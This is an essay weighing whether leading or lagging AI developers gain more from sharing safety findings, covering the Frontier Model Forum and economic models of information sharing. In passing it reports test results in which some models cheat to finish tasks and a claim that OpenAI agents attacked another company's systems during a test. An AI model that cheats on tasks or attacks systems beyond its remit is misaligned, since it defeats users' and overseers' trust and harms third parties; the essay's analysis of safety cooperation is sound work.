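# Who gains when AI developers share safety knowledge: the leaders or the laggards

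## What AI developers share, and what it means to lead or lag

Frontier AI developers are companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They compete for the same customers, but since 2023 some have shared knowledge about how their models fail and how people misuse them. Six large US companies do so through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit, and three of the six reportedly plan a second body to set common safety standards. Safety-sharing consortia like these are voluntary arrangements through which competing developers exchange safety knowledge or set common safety practices. It is an open question whether they mainly help trailing firms, leading firms, or both.

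It is not obvious whether leaders or laggards gain more from sharing safety knowledge, because a single exchange can have several effects. Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak, a reproducible technique for getting a model to release information or abilities that its safeguards should withhold, and tells a rival whose model has the same weakness. The rival learns of the problem without having to find it, which seems to favor the firm that is behind. But the discoverer may have a security team that can turn the next tip it receives into a fix within days, while the rival has few people to spare. Both firms may also benefit if sharing prevents a disaster involving the weaker model that would have led to public anger and new laws affecting the whole industry. There is almost no direct evidence of which effect is largest, and most public information about these exchanges comes from the FMF,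 which the participating companies fund and govern.

### Two scales: capability and safety practice

An AI developer can lead or lag its rivals in capability or in safety practice. Capability is what its models can do. Safety practice is what it does about their dangers: the tests it runs, the safeguards it builds, the policies it publishes and the outside scrutiny it accepts.

One common measure of capability is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the fifth version on 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. Google took the lead a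 day later, when Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, scored 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November Anthropic regained first place with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

The ranking also depends on the task. On AA-Briefcase, the knowledge-work test with the largest weight in that part of the index, Artificial Analysis placed Gemini 4 Carbon (1609) behind Grok 4.7 from xAI (1638), Muse Wonder from Meta (1659) and Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot (1678).

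The fullest comparison of safety practice is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank, publishes twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a company survey. An A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta was fourth. xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed. xAI scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

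The capability and safety rankings differ, although Anthropic and OpenAI do well on both. Google had the most capable model on the Intelligence Index at the end of October but ranked third on safety practice. The contrast is sharper for xAI, whose model beat Google's on the knowledge-work test even though the company had a failing safety grade. Safety rankings also change quickly. Between two editions of the safety index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

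A company's practices and its models' behaviour are also different things. The Future of Life Institute grades companies, including their governance. Gray Swan, a security firm, attacks and observes the models themselves and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its tests counts how often a model cheats to complete an ordinary task. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google did very well, however, on resistance to malicious instructions planted in a prompt. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 64.7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro. Part of the gap between Google's results comes from comparing different models, since Gray Swan measured only 8.0% cheating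 in the newer Gemini 4 Neon. Even so, a firm can need help with one kind of failure while having something to teach about another, so "the safety leader" is a less precise label than a single grade suggests.

On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a separate safety index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

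### Inside and outside the group, absolute and relative gains

A trailing firm's position also depends on whether it belongs to the consortium, because firms outside it receive only what the group chooses to publish, not what members share with each other in confidence.

Four of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* belong to the FMF (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta), and they took the top four places. The index does not cover the other two members, Amazon and Microsoft. The five outsiders (Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom five places. This ranking does not show that membership makes companies safer. The FMF admits only firms that can show a record on safety, so its members may already have been stronger on safety when they joined. Information sharing is one of the index's six domains, so taking part in an exchange may itself raise a grade. In the previous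 edition, xAI, an outsider, ranked above Meta, a member.

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger. The Forum says all of these frameworks identify advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Among developers outside the Forum, the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with a framework and urged the other four to publish a full one.

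A firm makes an absolute gain from a consortium if it is better off than it would be without it, after counting fees and staff time. It makes a relative gain if its position against rivals improves. In an invented example, attackers get past the leader's safeguards in 4 of 100 attempts, and past those of each of two laggards in 40 of 100. The leader and one laggard then form a consortium. A year later their figures are 2 and 10, while the excluded laggard's is still 40. Both members have gained in absolute terms. The laggard in the consortium has also gained on the leader, since the gap between them has shrunk from 36 points to 8. The leader has gained slightly on the excluded laggard, since that gap has grown from 36 points to 38.

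A leader that shares safety knowledge benefits if it fears accidents anywhere in the industry, but it also weakens its own selling point if it markets its models as safer. Developers appear to watch their relative position. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds, and that some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do.

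### Forms of cooperation

Developers cooperate on safety in four main ways.

Companies share threat information when they warn each other about an attack, an attacker or a weakness, as cybersecurity firms routinely do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the FMF to share such warnings about adversarial distillation, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Adversarial distillation is the training of a model on a rival's outputs in violation of the rival's terms of use.

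Shared research means that several companies pay for work whose results all of them can use, and often outsiders as well.

In mutual testing, a developer runs its own safety tests on a rival's model. The rival gets an outside check of its model, and the tester learns how its methods work on a system it did not build.

Common standards are agreed ways of testing, rating or handling a danger. The most ambitious plan for them is a self-regulatory body with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards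 Authority for Frontier AI*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also the three highest-graded companies in the *AI Safety Index*.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the FMF on 26 July 2023. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, listed four objectives: advancing safety research, identifying best practices, sharing knowledge with governments, academics and civil society, and supporting uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. It also promised "trusted, secure mechanisms" for companies and governments to share information about risks. The founders said the work would benefit the entire AI ecosystem, partly through a public library of tests and solutions. The FMF therefore planned from the start to share some knowledge publicly, where it could help anyone, and some confidentially.

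To join the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in May 2024, Amazon and Meta had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into their development. How far behind a member may fall depends on what counts as a frontier model. In 2023 the founders meant models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. The current definition, in the FMF's *Our mission*, is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A company can therefore trail the best by several months and still qualify. The FMF says it chose the wider definition to bring in more firms able to contribute.

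The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, but it does not lobby. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, runs it under a board drawn from its member companies. The FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member per company, so leading and lagging firms formally have equal weight. Most of the board members come from policy or public affairs.

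The organisation is funded by members' fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and somewhat more than half went to programmes. With that budget it cannot do much research of its own, so whatever members gain from the exchange must come largely from each other's staff.

Research funding goes through the separate AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative that the four founding companies set up with philanthropic donors in late 2023. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in a first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in a second, in November 2025. One product is the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the test, and safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it. Laggards outside the FMF therefore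 have access to at least some of what its members paid for.

### The information-sharing agreement of March 2025

The confidential exchange took longer to arrange. The FMF began with briefings on material that members had already published. When Anthropic described several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI issued reports on malicious users, the FMF made sure that the right researchers at the other companies heard about it. Meanwhile the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three categories of information:

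- Vulnerabilities: flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (the planting of harmful material in training data).
- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them, including who the attackers may be and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in offensive hacking, or in acting autonomously.

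A member that receives such information may use it only for specified purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) lists nine such purposes.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection | Improve detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust safety-specific training, for instance with synthetic data that closes a known safety gap |
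| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design benchmarks and staged attacks that reveal risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Advance research and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring | Detect anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
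| Vulnerability assessment | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

Every item on the list concerns safety or security, and several include the word "only" or "solely". These rules should reassure a capability leader that a rival will not use a safety warning to improve its own product, but they cannot remove the worry entirely. A company that learns that a competitor's model has reached some level of hacking skill has learned something about the state of the art, however it uses that knowledge. The issue brief does not describe how anyone checks that recipients keep to the list.

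It also does not mention any minimum contribution from members. In principle, members could therefore free ride, taking the benefit of the shared effort while contributing little to it.

The FMF gives practical reasons for keeping the scope narrow. If the exchange covers a few well-defined risks, it can connect the teams building defences and give them the information they need, and companies are more likely to keep taking part. A vague mandate could flood participants with material of little value, or leave nobody responsible for acting on a serious warning. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, made the same point to a US House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, urging a focus on signal rather than volume.

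Competition is another reason for the narrow scope. According to the issue brief, the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants expect it to bring regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. The FMF therefore built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law. The firm with the most to give away probably worries most about these risks, so leaders may take part only if the scope is narrow.

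### Reported results and participation since 2025

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* confirmed that members had shared the agreed kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop resources against cyber and biological misuse, including good-practice documents on handling requests that could serve either harmless or harmful ends, and datasets for testing models on such requests. In the May issue brief, the FMF called the first year of the exchange promising and reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

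Neither document contains any figures, and neither reports how many warnings passed through the system, which companies sent them, which acted on them or what changed as a result. The most informative phrase in either text about who gains is "across member firms", but it is compatible with any answer, since improvements could be spread across all six companies and still be large at one and trivial at another. The FMF is also an interested source, because its members fund it and sit on its board. It is easy to believe that information moved, because the members had gone to some trouble to make that possible, but the claim about improvements is harder to assess without a single example.

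The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has had the same six members since 2024. Its *Membership* page lists them, and Meserole named the same six in his testimony, adding that all of them were party to the agreement. In February the FMF said it intended to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it still described the expansion as work in progress. Its *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, shows no new member after Amazon and Meta and no announcement of an outside participant.

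The FMF's public work went further in November 2026, when it released a framework for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. An assessor scores each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likened it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The framework is meant to let different companies describe the same jailbreak in the same terms and fix the worst ones first. Executives from five of the six members endorsed it in the release, Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The release includes no statement from Meta and gives no reason for its absence. It invites comments from outside experts and organisations until 21 December 2026, so firms that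 cannot see the confidential exchange can still try to influence the framework.

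## The case that laggards gain most

In the case that laggards gain most, the leader is the firm in a safety-sharing consortium that is ahead in safety knowledge, and the laggards are the members that trail it. The member with the weakest safety practice has the most to learn from the others. Safety findings also cost much more to make than to copy. A team may need months to discover that a certain kind of prompt defeats a safeguard, while a rival can read the description in an afternoon. The leader makes most of the findings, so it also pays for most of them. On this view, a consortium moves knowledge from firms that paid for it to firms that did not, and the recipients then have less reason to pay for their own safety research.

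### Pooling ten findings with four

Suppose a leader has 10 safety findings and a laggard has 4, with 3 in common. Together they have 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 distinct findings. If they pool everything, each ends up with 11, so the leader gains 1 finding and the laggard gains 7. If each finding cost $1 million to make, the leader has paid $10 million and the laggard $4 million for the same 11. Both firms know more than before, but the leader has lost its advantage of 6 findings.

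The example assumes that all findings are equally valuable and that the laggard can use every one. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a firm needs its own expertise to apply what others tell it.

Now suppose that both firms expect to pool again next year, when the leader will make another 10 findings. The laggard will end the year with 11 findings if it does its usual work and 10 if it does none, so its $4 million buys 1 additional finding instead of the 4 it bought without the consortium. The leader's incentive also weakens, but much less. It will end the year with 11 findings if it does its usual work and 4 if it does none, so its $10 million buys 7 additional findings instead of 10.

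The laggard could drop the three of its four findings that duplicate the leader's, saving $3 million without shrinking the pool. The remaining one is the pool's eleventh finding, and an eleventh finding is probably worth less to the laggard than a fourth was, so it may stop paying for that one too. If it does, the pool contains only the leader's own 10 findings and the leader gains nothing.

A laggard that uses others' safety research can spend the money it saves on something else. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that money a developer spends on safety could often have gone into building a system faster. A firm can trail on safety without trailing on capability, as xAI's results show. Such a firm could use a rival's safety work to compete harder against that rival.

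### Firms that share security information

The closest economic models come from computer security. Around 2000 the US government encouraged companies to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), industry bodies for exchanging warnings about attacks. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, asked how this sharing would affect each member's own security spending.

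In this model, each of two firms protects one set of data and loses a fixed amount if that data is breached. Spending more makes a breach less likely, though each further dollar helps less. On its own, a firm spends until the last dollar cuts its expected loss by one dollar. When the firms share, a fraction of each firm's spending also protects the other. In the simplest version, that fraction protects a firm as well as its own spending does, so if the partner spends 4 and the fraction is 30%, the firm spends 1.2 less. The partner does the same, and both adjust until neither wants to change. If both share the same fraction s, a firm that would spend A alone, and whose partner would spend B alone, ends up spending (A − sB) / (1 − s²).

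The formula allows the firms to differ. The table applies it to a leader that would spend 10 on its own and a laggard that would spend 4. These figures are amounts of money, whereas the earlier ones were counts of findings.

| Fraction shared by each firm | Leader spends | Laggard spends | Leader saves | Laggard saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 9.70 | 3.03 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
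| 20% | 9.58 | 2.08 | 0.42 | 1.92 |
| 30% | 9.67 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 2.90 |
| 40% | 10.00 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

The laggard saves more than the leader at every level of sharing, and almost nine times as much at 30% sharing. The leader's saving peaks at about 20% and then shrinks, because the laggard has cut its own work so far that it has little left to share. At 40%, the laggard stops spending and the leader's saving falls to zero.

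Up to that point, the laggard saves money but becomes no safer. Each firm ends up with the same protection it would have bought alone, 10 for the leader and 4 for the laggard, so the gap in safety does not close. The laggard becomes safer only when more than 40% gets through, and at 100% it is as safe as the leader without spending anything. This result is uncomfortable for AI, because a consortium could save its members a good deal of effort and still leave the weakest member's models as easy to misuse as before.

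The exact balance depends on perfect substitution. Under other assumptions about how spending lowers risk, sharing can make a firm more or less secure. In one example by Gordon and colleagues, a firm with 100 at stake has a partner that spends 4 and shares a quarter of its work. The firm cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. It is still better off, because it saves more than the increase in its expected loss. But because of free riding, the two firms together would gain if either spent a little more than it chooses to.

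Everything so far takes the amount of sharing as given. When each firm chooses how much to share, Gordon and colleagues find that neither shares anything. Sending warnings affects the sender only by protecting its partner, which then spends less and has less to send back. In the 30% case, a leader that took the laggard's warnings and sent none would spend 8.80 instead of 9.67, while a laggard that did the same would spend 1.00 instead of 1.10. The leader therefore has more reason to stop sharing. Some survey evidence also suggests that firms share little. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 poll in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody about security incidents, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC.

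The suggested remedy is for the sharing body to bill each member for the losses that other members suffer, minus the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. Each firm then has a financial reason to care about its partners' breaches. But the body would need to know how much each member stands to lose and how spending changes that member's risk, and both would be very hard to estimate for frontier AI.

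Two assumptions limit what the model implies for unequal AI developers. The first is that a breach at one firm has no effect on its rival's profits, although Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a firm that profits from a rival's breach has a further reason to stay silent. The second is that outside information never makes a firm's own security work more valuable. If it did, they note, firms would respond to sharing by spending more, which they call unrealistic. The second assumption may be reasonable for a list of known attacks, but it is less obviously reasonable for research, where a good result from elsewhere can open up new work.

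### Firms that compete for customers

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with a model that includes customers. In the model, two firms sell competing products. Each first decides how much to invest in security and how much to share, then sets its price. A firm that shares lowers its rival's security costs. If it reports that a certain firewall keeps failing, for instance, the rival can avoid buying it. Sharing also makes customers more confident in the rival, while the firm that shares risks losing customers if news of its own breaches leaks.

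Sharing can still be profitable, because a rival with more confident customers can raise its price, which lets the first firm raise its own. Gal-Or and Ghose find that when one firm shares or invests more, the other does too, as long as a firm does not lose too many customers when its rival becomes more secure. The closer substitutes the two products are, the more the firms share, since they gain more from softer price competition. If sharing does not reassure customers, the firms share nothing.

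This result weakens the laggard view in two ways. The partner does not respond to the leader's work by cutting its own, and larger firms gain more because security investment has a higher return when sales are larger. But size is different from safety knowledge, so in this model a very large company with a weak safety record would gain a lot, while a small company with excellent safety research would not.

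Free riding returns when Gal-Or and Ghose assume that shared information lowers the rival's cost on every unit it sells, not just a fixed cost. The rival can then cut its price, so each firm has less reason to share. AI developers have both kinds of cost. Finding a jailbreak is a one-time expense, while running a filter costs money on every user request. A leader might therefore share jailbreaks readily but keep a cheaper filter to itself.

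In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, the two firms are equally good at using the information they receive. They suggest, in a preliminary remark on unequal firms, that the more able firm may be more tempted to underinvest and share less, in which case the leader could be the free rider.

### Firms that cooperate on research

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models research that lowers production costs. Two identical firms each choose a research budget and then compete on how much to sell. Each firm's unit cost falls by the amount of its own research plus a fraction β of its rival's. This fraction is the spillover, which each firm receives without paying for it. The paper compares firms that set their research budgets separately with firms that set them jointly but still compete for customers.

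Joint budgets raise research when β is above 0.5 and lower it when β is below 0.5. One firm's research helps its rival by cutting the rival's costs a little, but it cuts the firm's own costs more, which takes sales from the rival. Above 0.5 the help is larger than the harm. Firms that set budgets together take this net benefit to the rival into account, while firms that set them separately ignore it and do too little research.

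With illustrative values in their formulas (a − A = 10 and bγ = 2) and a spillover of 20%, each firm does 2.6 units of research when it decides alone and 1.6 when the firms decide jointly. With a spillover of 80%, the figures are 1.8 and 3.1.

A consortium that shares findings but lets each member set its own safety budget increases the spillover. With these numbers, the firms' research falls from 2.6 units to 1.8. Their costs stay the same because each borrows more from the other, but they miss the much larger gain from setting budgets together. The Frontier Model Forum looks like this kind of consortium, since it has published no minimum contribution for its members. Its AI Safety Fund, which pays for shared research, is a small exception.

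d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in a correction published under the same title, added that spillovers should be larger between members of a cooperative agreement than between members and outsiders. *R&D Spillovers through RJV Cooperation* supports part of this with company data, finding that firms in research joint ventures absorb each other's technological spillovers better. A laggard inside the group would then have more opportunity to free ride than one outside it.

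The 1988 model cannot show which of two unequal firms gains more, because its two firms are identical. Models with one-way spillovers are closer to the laggard's case, in which seven findings flow one way and one flows back. Amir and Wooders show in *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles and Research Joint Ventures* that when knowledge flows only one way, even firms that start out identical always choose different amounts of research. One becomes an innovator and the other an imitator, and they end up with different sizes. A related paper, *Effects of One-Way Spillovers on Market Shares, Industry Price, Welfare* (1999), finds that a joint laboratory always benefits consumers in such a market but raises profits only under additional assumptions, so firms may be unwilling to set one up.

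### Spillovers between AI developers

The argument about AI itself is less developed. Askell and colleagues describe responsible development as a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if all took care, but each is tempted to cut corners. They note that companies tend to underinvest in safety when the benefits go to people other than their customers, and that a follower can have advantages over the first firm in a market, such as being able to "free-ride on the R&D of the front-runner". The passage on followers is about research in general and draws on studies of other markets. Askell and colleagues treat the solutions that joint safety research could produce as a reason for companies to cooperate, but do not work out whether leaders or laggards would gain more from them.

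The paper also contains a partial defense of free riding. If followers can use the leader's work, coming first is worth less, and companies have less reason to rush and neglect safety. Whether this outweighs the loss of safety research depends on how much of the leader's advantage the follower can copy, and safety findings may be only a small part of that advantage.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends the idea to capability research. In the model, each competing developer gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If all developers published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. Pooling therefore discourages capability research, which is welcome because that research is dangerous. Discouraging safety research would be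 unwelcome, but Gan holds each developer's safety effort fixed, so the model does not show whether pooling safety findings would have that effect.

### Withholding and reciprocity

The most obvious objection to the laggard view is that leaders do not have to share everything. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is voluntary, and a company can report a jailbreak without explaining the training method that fixed it. Laggards can withhold findings too, and a consortium can make rules against withholding. The table shows how much the outcome depends on the terms of exchange, using the same firms with 10 and 4 findings.

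| Terms of exchange | Leader ends with | Laggard ends with |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 10 | 4 |
| Both share everything | 11 | 11 |
| Leader holds back 4 of the 7 findings the laggard lacks | 11 | 7 |
| One finding in return for one | 11 | 5 |
| Leader shares everything, laggard nothing | 10 | 11 |

Defenders of the laggard view can reply that under moderate withholding the laggard still gains 3 findings to the leader's 1, and that the leader would have to withhold 6 of its 7 before the two gained equally. But this count weighs all findings equally, and a leader that withholds anything will probably withhold its best ones. A better reply is that some knowledge gets out even when a leader wants to keep it private. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin note that firms find it harder to keep the results of generic research to themselves than those of specific, applied development. General methods of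 testing a model would then spread, while a fix for one product might stay private and be of little use to a rival anyway.

A reciprocity rule directly targets free riding. If firms must trade findings one for one, each gains 1 finding and the original gap of 6 remains. A looser rule, under which members that contribute nothing lose access, puts far more pressure on the laggard than on the leader, because the laggard loses 7 findings if the exchange breaks down and the leader loses 1. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation is easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because they can reward good conduct and retaliate against bad. Gal-Or and Ghose find something similar when one firm commits first. That firm shares and invests more than it would if both chose at the same time, expecting the other to follow, and both earn higher profits.

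These rules are hard to enforce, however, because nobody outside a company knows what it has discovered. A laggard can meet a quota with trivial findings, which would fill the exchange with the low-value material the Frontier Model Forum wants to avoid. It can also say, perhaps truthfully, that it has found nothing. Askell and colleagues concede that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, and that rivals cannot easily respond to a breach without a clear line. Outside audits could help by checking how much safety work a company does, which is easier to observe than what it knows. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, commits its signatories to safety controls and audits, according to Gan, but sets no penalties.

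The threat of exclusion also works only if laggards expect future access to be valuable. Askell and colleagues note that if AI progress is very rapid, development may be more like a one-shot game than a repeated one. A laggard that expects the competition to be decided within a year or two has little to lose from being cut off afterwards, and could use the leader's findings while doing almost no safety research of its own.

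## The case that leaders gain most

Leaders may gain more from sharing than laggards, partly because a laggard that stops doing safety research can use a leader's findings only if it still employs people who understand them. A leader here means a firm that is ahead in capability, money and users, and usually in safety knowledge too. Such a firm may be able to do more with each finding it receives. It may also gain without receiving any knowledge. Common standards may resemble what it already does, membership in a sharing group may earn it public trust and delay stricter law, and cooperation with other leaders may help keep smaller rivals behind.

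The first of these mechanisms, absorptive capacity, is based on economic research about manufacturers. Evidence for the others comes mostly from a public dispute that began in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the leading developers to slow down together. Several people in that dispute run or invest in companies that its outcome would affect.

### Absorptive capacity

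Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal set out the idea in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) and developed it in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They argued that a firm's research produces new results and also keeps the firm able to learn from other people's results. A team that has spent a year trying to break its own model can tell quickly whether a rival's jailbreak report matters, while a newly hired team may not know how to assess it.

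In the 1989 model, a firm's useful knowledge is z = M + γ(θR + T). M is the firm's own research, R is its rivals' research, θ is the fraction of that research that leaks out, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university work. γ is absorptive capacity, the fraction of θR + T that the firm can use. γ rises with M, so a firm that cuts its own research also loses some of what it was getting from others.

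Spillovers therefore discourage research, because rivals share the benefit, but they also encourage it, because a firm with more to learn from outside has more reason to stay able to learn. Using data on US manufacturers, Cohen and Levinthal found that firms generally responded more strongly to opportunities in basic science, which is hard to absorb from outside, than to those in applied science. Gordon and colleagues left this incentive to do research out of their model of security sharing, since they assumed that outside information never makes a firm's own work more valuable.

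In the earlier example, a leader had 10 safety findings and a laggard had 4, with 3 in common. Pooling gave the leader 1 new finding and the laggard 7. If the leader can use 90% of what it receives and the laggard only 30%, the leader gains 0.9 usable findings and the laggard 2.1.

| Share of received findings the laggard can use | Leader's gain | Laggard's gain | Leader's remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
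| 90% | 0.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 6.2 |

A laggard that can use 30% of what it receives still gains more than the leader, although the leader keeps most of its original advantage of 6 findings. The leader gains more only if the laggard can use less than about 13%. Weak absorptive capacity greatly reduces the laggard's gain, but by itself it rarely makes the leader gain more.

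The number of users can reverse this result. If each finding protects ten times as many users at the leader, the leader's gain becomes 9 and the laggard's 2.1, though each of the laggard's users still sees the larger improvement. These figures measure the total protection the exchange adds, not what each company earns from it. Counting users also favours whichever firm has more of them, as Gal-Or and Ghose's model did, whether or not that firm leads on safety.

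Absorptive capacity is a stronger objection to the argument about free riding. When the laggard could use all of the leader's findings, its $4 million of research bought only 1 additional finding in a year of pooling. If a laggard that did no research could use none of them, it would end the year with 6.1 findings if it did the research and none if it didn't. The $4 million would then buy 6.1 findings, compared with 4 without a consortium, so sharing would give the laggard more reason to do its own work. The consortium weakens that incentive only if a laggard doing no research could still use more than about a fifth of what it received.

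Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm which stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to recognise important developments and so never catch up. If that holds for AI safety, an early leader could benefit for years from sharing.

It is hard to say how unequal AI developers are in this respect. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow. Few small developers could do the same, but Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, so the difference is probably larger between members of the Frontier Model Forum and outsiders than among the members. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that other companies could adopt safety techniques once Anthropic had published them, so he seems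 to expect others to learn easily.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of entrenchment

The other mechanisms concern the rules of the industry more than the flow of knowledge, and the main text in the argument over them is Amodei's first essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He proposes three steps:

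1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practice. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

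Part of the second step is voluntary. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set standards together "in parallel with the regulatory route", because laws take time. He still thinks regulating all US frontier companies would work best, since it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate.

Critics replied within days. On 15 September, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law, said of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He called this a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Two days earlier, in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules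 for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer, had accepted that AI needs guardrails but called the leading US companies "a cartel by any other name" and asked who would write the rules. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, told the companies to drop the pretence that they needed a suspension of antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", in a reply quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

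Ferguson objected mainly to regulation combined with an exemption, Sacks to a joint slowdown, and Gomez to a few companies setting standards for everyone. A company that tells a rival about a jailbreak does none of these things. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver to do so. The critics could be right about the larger plan even if sharing warnings did little to entrench anyone.

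### Standards that follow the leaders' practice

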